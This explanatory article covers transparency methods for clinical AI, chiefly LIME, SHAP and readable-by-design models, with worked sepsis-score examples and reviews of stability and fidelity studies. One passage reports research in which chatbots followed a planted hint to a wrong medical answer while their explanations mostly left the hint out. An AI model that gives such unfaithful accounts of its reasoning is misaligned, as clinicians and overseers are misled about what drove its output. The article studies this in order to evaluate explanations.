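# SHAP, LIME and neurosymbolic architectures as transparency tools for clinical AI: strengths and limits

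## What does it mean to make a clinical AI model transparent?

A clinical AI model is transparent to the extent that people can find out what patient data it uses, what it outputs, and how it gets from one to the other. Many models fall short on the last point. A nurse may see a risk score, or a radiologist a suspected diagnosis, without being able to follow the computation behind it. Researchers have tried two broad remedies. One is to leave the model unchanged and use a separate method to explain its predictions. The best-known of these methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which approximates the model with a simpler one for cases similar to a given patient's, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which assigns each input a share of the prediction. The other remedy is to build the model partly from components that people can read, as neurosymbolic systems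 do by combining a neural network with explicit concepts and rules.

### What goes in, what comes out, and why the middle is hard to read

A prediction model's inputs are called features, such as a laboratory value, a vital sign, the patient's age or a region of an image. Its output is usually a probability. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later.

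eCARTv5 is a prognostic model that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for hospital wards. As Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe it, the model takes 97 features, among them vital signs, laboratory values, nursing notes and the time of day, and estimates the chance that the patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Staff see a number from 0 to 100. Older warning scores such as NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, give points for each abnormal vital sign, and anyone with a pencil can redo the sum.

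eCARTv5 is too complex to calculate by hand because it consists of gradient-boosted trees. A single decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no questions (is the respiratory rate above 24? is the patient over 70?) that ends in a number, and a clinician can follow it step by step. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small trees, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up all the outputs. Respiratory rate may appear in dozens of trees, with a different cut-off each time and alongside different features. The effect of a rate of 26 on the risk can't be read from any one part of the model, because it depends on the patient's other features.

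A neural network uses layers of weighted sums instead of flowcharts. The first layer computes weighted sums of the features and passes each one through a non-linear function, and the results feed into the next layer. Training produces the weights as numbers with no clinical names. Both kinds of model are black boxes because a person can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) points out that technical experts cannot follow it either, so the problem is not simply that doctors lack training in statistics.

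Hospitals accept opaque models because they can be more accurate. Across 1.77 million past admissions, eCARTv5 scored 0.834 and NEWS, which does not use AI, scored 0.766, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. But opaque models are not always more accurate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. A version of eCART came first, but NEWS beat the other two AI scores.

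### An invented sepsis score

With 97 features it is hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one, so a much smaller model helps. Sepsis is organ failure that sets in when the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Suppose a hospital scores the risk of it like this:

risk = 0.05 + 0.10L + 0.10H + 0.40LH

L is 1 if the patient's blood lactate is high (often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) and 0 if not. H is 1 if blood pressure is low and 0 if not. The hospital also records fever, F, but the formula has no term for it, so the model ignores it. The numbers are made up and have no clinical standing. They give four possible risks:

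| | Lactate normal | Lactate high |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure normal | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Blood pressure low | 0.15 | 0.65 |

One patient has all three signs: high lactate, low blood pressure and fever. The risk is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.65. Most of it comes from the last term, which is added only when lactate is high and blood pressure is low.

### Four questions behind "why?"

Someone who asks why this patient scored 0.65 may be asking any of four questions, and an answer to one can badly mislead them if they take it as an answer to another.

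The inputs that moved a prediction are usually shown as a set of attributions, numbers that measure how much each feature contributed, as a given method defines contribution. The definition matters because features can act together. In the sepsis score, the 0.40 belongs to lactate and blood pressure jointly, so a method that must give each feature its own number needs a rule for splitting it. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, produced attributions for a neural network that does a similar job to eCARTv5. For one patient, the contribution from the oxygen concentration delivered about 26 hours after admission was 4.5 standard deviations above the average contribution. They also tried rules, which list conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same. For the sepsis patient, the rule would be that if lactate is high and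 blood pressure is low, the risk is 0.65, whatever the temperature.

Transparency can mean showing how a model behaves across a whole patient population. A common tool for this is the partial dependence plot, which sets a feature to the same value for every patient, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. On a ward where one patient in twenty has low blood pressure, for example, switching everyone from normal to high lactate raises the average predicted sepsis risk by 0.12. For a patient whose blood pressure is already low, the same switch raises it by 0.50. Both figures are correct, but a doctor who applied the ward average to that patient would underestimate the effect by a factor of about four.

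A counterfactual explanation shows what would change the output by presenting an altered patient with a different result. For the sepsis patient, either normal lactate or normal blood pressure alone would lower the output to 0.15. In the example from Brown and colleagues, a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, less supplied oxygen and a higher blood pressure would together have taken the patient out of the top 5 percent of risk.

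None of these explanations can show what causes the disease, though readers can easily assume they do. If the laboratory corrected a mistaken lactate reading, the score would fall from 0.65 to 0.15, but the patient would be as ill as before. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a real case from 2015 in which a risk model had learned that patients with asthma were *less* likely to suffer complications. Such patients typically receive aggressive care, which the model could not account for. An accurate explanation of that model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, but treating this as a reason to send asthmatic patients home could kill someone.

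### Explaining afterwards, or readable from the start

LIME, SHAP, partial dependence plots and counterfactuals are all post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is trained. Attributions for one patient are a local explanation, while a partial dependence plot is a global one because it describes the model's behaviour across a population.

In principle, a model that is readable by design needs no second method to explain it, because readers can follow its working directly. Examples include the sepsis formula, short decision trees, logistic regression with a modest number of terms, and rule lists. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend such models as the primary choice in high-stakes clinical settings, but warn that they can oversimplify where features interact in complicated ways, and that a rule-based model becomes hard to read when it has many rules.

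Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" has to be checked. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Researchers had read those weights as a built-in explanation until later tests cast doubt on whether they reflected what drove the output.

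### Fidelity, plausibility and stability

Checking an explanation requires a standard for what makes it good. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by FDA staff, distinguishes several standards. Fidelity, which other authors call faithfulness, is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person who knows the subject. Stability, which the framework calls consistency, is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The term also covers how little it changes when the method is rerun or the model is retrained.

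Suppose a method explained the sepsis patient's predicted risk of 0.65 by listing fever, high lactate and low blood pressure. Most clinicians would find this plausible, since fever is a textbook sign of infection. But the explanation is wrong about fever, because the predicted risk stays at 0.65 when F changes from 1 to 0. A faithful explanation would leave fever out, and might well look odd to clinicians.

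An explanation can also look wrong but describe the model accurately. Lago and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap (an overlay that colours the regions that mattered) would highlight the background and not the tumour. It would look absurd, but it would correctly show what the broken model relied on, which is presumably the explanation a hospital most needs to see.

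Explanation methods can produce plausible heatmaps that don't reflect what a model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on random labels. A heatmap that stays the same under these changes can't be describing what the network learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. Many of the others still produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero for a network that could do no better than guess. Those maps were also very stable, so stability alone is weak evidence that a heatmap reflects what the network learned.

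A chatbot can give fluent medical reasons for an answer without mentioning what led to it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to three models from 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 86 to 92 percent correctly. When a line was added stating that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74 to 85 percent of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. When an explanation left out the hint, a reader would see a medical argument for an answer that, judging by the models' earlier accuracy, the model probably chose because of the hint.

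The same team blanked out the stated reasoning steps one at a time and found that only about a tenth of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence, because an exam question often contains several clues that are each enough to answer it. But *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) similarly found that only 19 percent of the symptoms that clinical language models cited as reasons drove the answer.

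Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because anyone who could would already understand the model and need no explanation. Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right therefore doesn't test its fidelity. Nor does checking whether explanations improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when they saw punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't reflect the model's reasoning. Fidelity can instead be tested on the model itself, by removing the feature that supposedly mattered most and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful in every case, since any explanation simpler than the model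 loses some information, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is and for which inputs.

### Who wants to see what

Developers want to find faults in the model. In an example from Lago and colleagues, a model is biased towards one group because its training data were unbalanced. A developer who learns this can collect more data, but a doctor can only decide whether to use the output. Much of the research still serves developers first. Every study reviewed in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* produced explanations for highly technical readers.

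Clinicians want short explanations that are relevant to the patient they are treating. Of the 39 nurses and physicians whom Brown and colleagues surveyed, 30 preferred to see only the top few features, and 18 wanted more than one type of explanation together. They rated attributions above counterfactuals and rules, though these are self-reports from two academic medical centres and the differences were modest. Some clinicians want an instruction more than a reason. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, showed people a tool that predicts postpartum depression and recommends a referral when the score is above 30 percent. One health professional who was shown a score of 32 asked, "But what do I do with this information?"

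Patients in the same interviews generally wanted to see all the features, including those they could not change, but in plainer words than the record system's "hyperemesis" or "thyroid preparations". Many wanted a professional to interpret the result. They also asked questions that a list of features cannot answer, such as how accurate the tool was for them personally and whether a high score might lead someone to involve child protective services.

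Regulators use the word transparency broadly. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles agreed with the Canadian and British regulators, covers a device's intended use, development, performance, known failures and the populations missing from its data. It also includes the "logic" behind an output, "when available". A manufacturer could therefore provide much of this information for a black-box model without explaining any individual prediction. Providing only a SHAP chart would leave out most of it.

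## How does LIME explain one patient's prediction?

LIME alters a patient's data many times, records what the black-box model predicts for each altered version, and fits a simple formula to those predictions. People read this formula, called a surrogate, in place of the model. It only has to approximate the model for cases close to this patient, which is far easier than approximating it for all patients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works with any model that returns a prediction because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

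### From a patient's record to a short formula

LIME first turns the patient's record into components that can each be on or off. "On" keeps what the patient has, and "off" removes or replaces it. In a clinical note, each word is a component, and switching it off deletes the word or replaces it with a placeholder. In an image, the components are super-pixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, and switching one off usually paints it grey.

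For tables of numbers, LIME needs an extra step that groups each feature's values into ranges. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the public software does this. By default, it divides each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training patients. For each sample it generates, LIME then marks a feature as "on" if its value falls in the same bin as the patient's. The explanation therefore refers to a range, such as "lactate in the top quarter", rather than the exact reading.

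The choice of components limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, where hiding patches can't reveal that the overall tint mattered. LIME would presumably have the same problem with a chest X-ray model that relied on the brightness of the whole film.

Next, LIME generates random variants of the patient, typically several thousand, by switching components on and off. For tabular data, the software picks a random bin for each feature and draws a number from that bin. Because it does this separately for each feature, some variants combine values that rarely occur together in real patients. The black-box model then makes a prediction for each variant.

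Variants that resemble the patient should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight using an exponential kernel:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the patient's record, z is a variant, and D is the distance between them. In a common version, D² is the number of components switched off. The kernel width, σ, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An unaltered copy of the record always has weight 1. If σ is 1, a variant with one component off has weight 0.37, and a variant with two off has weight 0.14.

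Finally, LIME looks for the surrogate that best satisfies this objective:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

The black-box model is f, and g is one candidate from a family G of simple models, here linear formulas with one coefficient per component. "Argmin" means choosing the g that makes the bracket as small as possible, and ξ(x) is the winner, the explanation for patient x. The local loss, L, measures how badly g imitates f near the patient:

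L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

LIME measures the surrogate's error by squaring the gap between the model's prediction f(z) and the surrogate's prediction g(z′) for each variant, multiplying it by the variant's weight, and adding up the results. The surrogate's only input is z′, the variant's pattern of ons and offs.

The complexity penalty, Ω, keeps the explanation short. In the original paper, Ω is zero if at most K coefficients are nonzero and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K components. Checking every possible set of K components would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with lasso, a kind of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the chosen ones by ordinary least squares. The public software can instead keep every component and use ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero without removing any.

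LIME produces a short list of signed numbers. In *Explainable Ensemble-Based Machine Learning Models for Detecting the Presence of Cirrhosis* (2023), for example, a model estimated that one patient with hepatitis C had a 77 percent chance of cirrhosis. LIME listed body mass index, two measurements of viral RNA and two of the liver enzyme ALT as raising the prediction.

### LIME on the sepsis score

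The invented sepsis score is small enough to check by hand. The same patient has all three signs and a risk of 0.65, and "off" means a normal value. Three components make eight on/off patterns, so LIME can use all of them instead of a random sample. We also assume that the surrogate has a constant term and no penalty.

If all eight patterns count equally, lactate and blood pressure each get a coefficient of 0.30 and fever gets 0. The constant is −0.05, so the surrogate predicts −0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.55 for a patient whose risk is 0.65. Narrowing the kernel changes the numbers:

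| Kernel width σ | Coefficient for lactate, and for blood pressure | Surrogate's risk for this patient (model: 0.65) | Surrogate's risk with all three signs normal (model: 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (equal weights) | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.62 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.65 | −0.34 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.35 |

Fever stays at 0 in every row, correctly, because the score ignores it. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the tabular version of LIME gives no credit to unused features, apart from noise from random sampling. This is a strength because fever would look plausible in an explanation of sepsis even when the score ignored it.

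The other coefficients change because high lactate adds 0.50 to the risk when blood pressure is low but only 0.10 when it is normal. With equal weights, blood pressure is low in half the patterns and normal in the other half, so the surrogate's lactate coefficient is the average of the two effects, 0.30. A narrow kernel puts nearly all the weight on patterns that keep this patient's low blood pressure, so the coefficient approaches 0.50.

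*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes both extremes. Equal weighting gives the Banzhaf value, which is the average effect of switching a feature on across all combinations of the others. As the kernel shrinks, the result approaches leave-one-out, the drop in the prediction when only that feature is removed.

A doctor who wants to know how the score would change if only the lactate were normal needs the narrow surrogate's coefficient. But the two narrow coefficients add up to 1.00, more than the patient's whole risk, so they can't be read as shares of it. The narrow surrogate is also useless for less similar patients, and gives one with no warning signs an impossible risk of −0.35.

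The wide surrogate's error of 0.10 for the patient it explains reflects a broader problem. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg showed that a simplified version of LIME for tabular data generally misses the prediction it is explaining, even when the black-box model is linear. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing users that estimate. This seems a minimum for clinical use, since a list of coefficients doesn't show whether the fit is good.

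### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose workings they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, so that each model used at most ten words from any one review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 percent of those words.

In their best-known experiment, LIME's developers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

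They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were right, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighted patches.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
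|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group reviewed the predictions a second time without explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow anyway. The fault was also very easy to see. It would be much harder to spot a clinical model giving slightly too much weight to one laboratory value.

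In two other experiments, people recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The participants were not machine learning experts. The first classifier relied on words that happened to be linked to one class in the training data. For example, "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. This classifier scored 94.0 percent on held-out posts but only 57.3 percent on a separate set of web pages. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6 percent on the posts and 69.0 percent on the web pages.

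Anyone choosing by the usual held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. The workers, 100 in each condition, saw explanations of up to six words for each of six posts, and they were good at picking the better classifier. A simpler method, which removes the most influential words one after another, also worked well, though LIME did better. So part of the benefit came from seeing influential words, whichever method selected them.

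In the last experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each produced a cleaned version, five new people worked on each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. These experiments support LIME as a way to find faults in a model, which is a developer's job, but no participant used an explanation to decide about a patient.

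### Why the same patient can get different explanations

Random sampling is the most obvious cause of instability, because a second run on the same patient and model uses different variants, which shifts the coefficients. Researchers measure this by repeating the run and comparing the results. For example, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the rank correlation between runs.

LIME's explanations of the same prediction can differ widely from one run to the next. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME twice on one image, using 16,384 variants of the image each time. The overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

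They traced the problem to the kernel. With 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, a variant with half its patches hidden gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A variant with one patch hidden gets about 10⁻⁷, and only about 2 in 100,000 random variants are that close to the original. Almost all the sampled variants therefore have negligible weight, so the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

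For the sepsis score, with 5,000 random variants and the same width, a ridge penalty of 1 would shrink LIME's coefficients for lactate and blood pressure from 0.50 each to almost exactly zero, although the model uses no other inputs.

How the software measures distance matters as much as the width. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* examined a default setting for images that uses a different distance, based on the proportion of patches kept, and gives a variant with half its patches hidden a weight of about 0.71. With 10 to 25 features, the defaults for images, text and tables all gave nearly the same answer as weighting all variants equally. LIME's "local" explanations may therefore be hardly local, and a reader can't tell from the width alone.

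Generating more variants reduces the sampling noise but takes more computing time, and it doesn't show which width is right. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a model that used two features, 10x₁ − 10x₂. The explanation included both features at a width of 1, but the second disappeared at 0.53. In their later paper, on a model trained on wine data, some coefficients changed sign as the width varied, so a feature that had counted towards a prediction was now shown as counting against it.

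Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built data with six groups of cases, each with its own set of important features. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. For several groups, LIME mostly picked the features that separated the groups and missed the ones that mattered within the group. When they drew the variants ten times closer for one of these cases, the right features appeared. They could easily confirm this fix because they had made the data and knew which features were right, which a hospital doesn't know in advance. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice of width as a significant problem, especially with many features.

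Binning adds another source of variation for tabular data. Two patients whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if one has a lactate just inside the top quarter and the other has the highest in the hospital. A patient just below the boundary may get quite a different explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that using five bins instead of four could bring every coefficient of a linear model close to zero, because the example they explained then fell in the middle bin for each feature, where the effects of higher and lower values cancelled out.

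These problems differ from the measured disagreement between LIME and SHAP, which a later section covers. Here one method disagrees with itself.

### Repairs

In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues surveyed the many proposed versions of LIME and warned that fixing one weakness can worsen another. For example, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes how DLIME replaces random variants with clusters of real data, so every run gives the same answer. But Tan and colleagues point out that the surrogate may then fit the model poorly around the case being explained. OptiLIME instead searches for a width that balances fit against stability for each case, which takes more computation.

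GLIME, Tan and colleagues' fix for LIME, draws variants close to the original, whereas LIME draws them everywhere and discounts most of them. On 100 images, GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 variants, while LIME's overlap between runs was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000. This looks like a clear gain, because one version of GLIME has the same target as LIME and reaches it with far fewer variants.

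HF-LIME, from *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), changes both LIME's sampling and its surrogate. It draws variants from a ball around the patient and fits a formula made of straight segments with different slopes. For example, the risk could stay flat up to a certain lactate level and rise from there. The formula can also include products of features.

Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five datasets, three of them medical (diabetes, breast cancer and liver disease), with three types of black-box model and six kernel widths. They measured the typical gap between the surrogate's predicted probability and the model's. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's and 32 percent lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same kind of sampling but a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was 47 percent lower than LIME's, so most of the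 improvement seems to come from better sampling rather than from HF-LIME's nonlinear surrogate.

For a random forest on the diabetes data, at the narrowest width, the error fell from 0.072 to 0.009. For a neural network on the breast cancer data, LIME's error at its default width was 0.985, which is too large to be useful for a probability between 0 and 1. HF-LIME reduced that error to 0.287, which is still large enough to make a low risk look moderate. LEMON did better in this case, with an error of 0.228.

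The comparison somewhat favours HF-LIME, because the test cases were sampled in the same kind of way as its training data. Shrestha and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone could use the explanations. HF-LIME gets one number per feature by adding up the coefficients of all the terms that involve that feature, which hides the curvature that improved the fit.

Even a surrogate that reproduced the sepsis score exactly would not divide the joint term of 0.40 among the features involved. SHAP is built around a rule for dividing such joint effects.

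## How does SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs?

SHAP starts from the prediction for a reference patient or population and adds the patient's own features one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. The change can depend on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Each feature's average is its Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members.

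### Sharing a joint profit

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces SHAP's rule with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose Ana alone would bring in £10 a day, Ben alone £30, and the two together £60. Paying each of them what they would bring in alone leaves £20 unshared. Paying each what the company would lose without them costs £80, more than the £60 available. LIME's narrow kernel had this second problem with the sepsis score, where two coefficients of 0.50 added up to more than the whole risk.

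Shapley's rule averages what each person adds over the two orders in which they could arrive. If Ana comes first, she adds £10 and Ben then adds £50. If Ben comes first, he adds £30 and Ana then adds £30. The averages are £20 for Ana and £40 for Ben, which add up to £60. Game theorists call this a coalitional game, which consists of a set of players and a function, v, that gives the profit for every possible group of them.

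### The SHAP formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the prediction as the profit. A SHAP explanation is a sum:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

M is the number of features, and z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is missing. The starting value, φ₀, is the prediction when nothing is known about the patient, and φᵢ is the attribution for feature i. LIME's linear surrogate has the same form. The two methods differ in how they arrive at the coefficients, which in SHAP are:

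φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty set. Here v(S) is the model's prediction when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction from adding feature i. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i, (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and M! orders in total.

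Take the invented sepsis score, 0.05 + 0.10L + 0.10H + 0.40LH, and suppose that high lactate, low blood pressure and fever each occur in half of the hospital's patients, independently of one another. The average risk is then 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25. Among patients with high lactate the average is 0.40, and the same goes for low blood pressure. With both signs it is 0.65. For the patient who has all three signs, lactate's attribution comes from four sets:

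| Already known | Weight | Risk before adding lactate | Risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Fever | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Low blood pressure | 1/6 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Low blood pressure and fever | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The changes of 0.15 and 0.25 each get half the weight, so lactate gets 0.20. Blood pressure has the same role in the formula and also gets 0.20. Fever never changes the prediction, so it gets 0. Adding these values to the starting value gives the patient's risk: 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.65.

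### Three properties and a theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify this formula with three properties. One is local accuracy, which means that the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's prediction, as they did above. LIME doesn't guarantee this, as we saw with the sepsis score.

Missingness means that a feature marked as missing gets an attribution of zero. This is mostly a formality, and every earlier method Lundberg and Lee examined already had it. Shapley values also have a more useful property that is easy to confuse with missingness. A feature gets zero if adding it never changes v, which is why fever gets zero.

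Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever other features are known, that feature's attribution must not fall. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that an older method, named after its inventor Saabas, breaks this rule. In their first model, the risk is 80 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. The second model adds 10 points whenever there is a cough. The Saabas method follows the patient's path down the decision tree and attributes to each feature the change in the average prediction at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives cough 40 points in the first model and only 25 in the second, although the second model relies on cough more. The drop happens because the second tree splits on cough first, and the Saabas method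 uses only that one order. SHAP gives cough 30 points in the first model and 35 in the second.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that the Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form that have all three properties. The proof of Shapley's original result, which uses slightly different properties, helps explain why. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that any coalitional game breaks down into simple games, in each of which one particular group earns a fixed amount only if all its members are present. Players outside the group contribute nothing and get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. Each player's total is the sum of their shares across the simple games, so only one set of totals is possible.

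People also seem to find an equal split of joint effects natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed their first fever-and-cough tree to 34 people recruited online and asked how much of the 60 points above average risk they would assign to each symptom. The most common answer was 30 each. This supports the rule as intuitive for a two-feature model that people can see in full, but it doesn't show that anyone would correctly read a chart for a 97-feature model.

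### What does "missing" mean?

A model built for three inputs can't run on two, so someone must decide what replaces a missing input before the theorem applies. Lundberg and Lee state this condition in the theorem, which holds for a given way of turning "known" and "missing" into model inputs.

There are three common ways to fill the gaps. The first uses the values of a single reference patient, called the baseline. The marginal version uses values from many patients in a background dataset and averages the predictions. The conditional version also averages, but only over patients who match this one on the features already known. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they suggested approximating them by assuming that the features are independent, which leads to the marginal version. The marginal and conditional versions agree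 when the features are independent, as in the sepsis example. A later section covers correlated clinical measurements.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that these choices lead to such different attributions that the uniqueness result is meaningless. They add that the properties hold for v, which mixes the model with assumptions about patients, and need not hold for the model itself. They prefer a single baseline because a feature the model ignores then always gets zero. "Meaningless" seems too strong, since the theorem rules out other ways of dividing the prediction once v is fixed. But it doesn't help with choosing v, and that choice may matter more to a clinician.

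The explanation changes if the same sepsis patient is compared with one person who has none of the three signs. The starting risk is then 0.05. Lactate gets its own 0.10 plus half of the joint 0.40, which makes 0.30, and blood pressure gets the same. The sum is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.65. Lactate's share has risen by half, even though the model and the patient are the same and both explanations have all three properties.

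*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* links the two results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) contains a proof that the attribution against a population, in the marginal version, is the average of the attributions against each of its members. Four kinds of patient, equally common, make up the sepsis population (fever is left out because it always gets 0):

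| Baseline patient | Starting risk | Lactate | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| High lactate only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both signs | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A sign gets no credit when the baseline patient shares it. This can mislead in a unit where nearly everyone is very ill. Suppose nine in ten patients in an intensive care unit have low blood pressure and half have high lactate, again independently. Against that population the starting risk is 0.37, and SHAP credits lactate with 0.24 and blood pressure with only 0.04. The 0.04 correctly reflects how little this patient's blood pressure sets them apart from the rest of the unit. But a doctor might conclude from it that low blood pressure hardly matters to the score, although a normal blood pressure would bring the score down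 from 0.65 to 0.15.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore treats the reference as something the person seeking the explanation must choose deliberately, not as a technical setting. Chen and colleagues give the example of comparing an older man's predicted risk of death with that of other older men. The explanation then shows how he differs from his peers, whereas his age would probably take up much of an explanation that compared him with the general population.

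There may be no neutral baseline that suits every purpose. Some software uses zero for every feature. Chen and colleagues try this on a linear model that includes a person's height, weight and gender. For the same man, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. Using the average of each feature removes this problem, but then the reference person is half male and half female.

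### Kernel SHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires calculating v for every set of features. The sepsis score has 8 such sets, while eCARTv5, the hospital warning score with 97 features, has about 10²⁹. In the marginal version, calculating v for each set takes one prediction per background patient.

Kernel SHAP gets round this by sampling on/off patterns and fitting a weighted linear formula, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that, if the fit uses every on/off pattern and no complexity penalty, one particular weighting makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values:

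π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

Here |z′| is the number of features switched on, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of patterns with that many on. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the formula to match the model exactly for the patient and for the baseline. Among the other patterns, the weight is highest when nearly all features are on or nearly all are off. With ten features, a pattern with one or nine on has a weight of 0.1, while a pattern with five on has a weight of about 0.0014.

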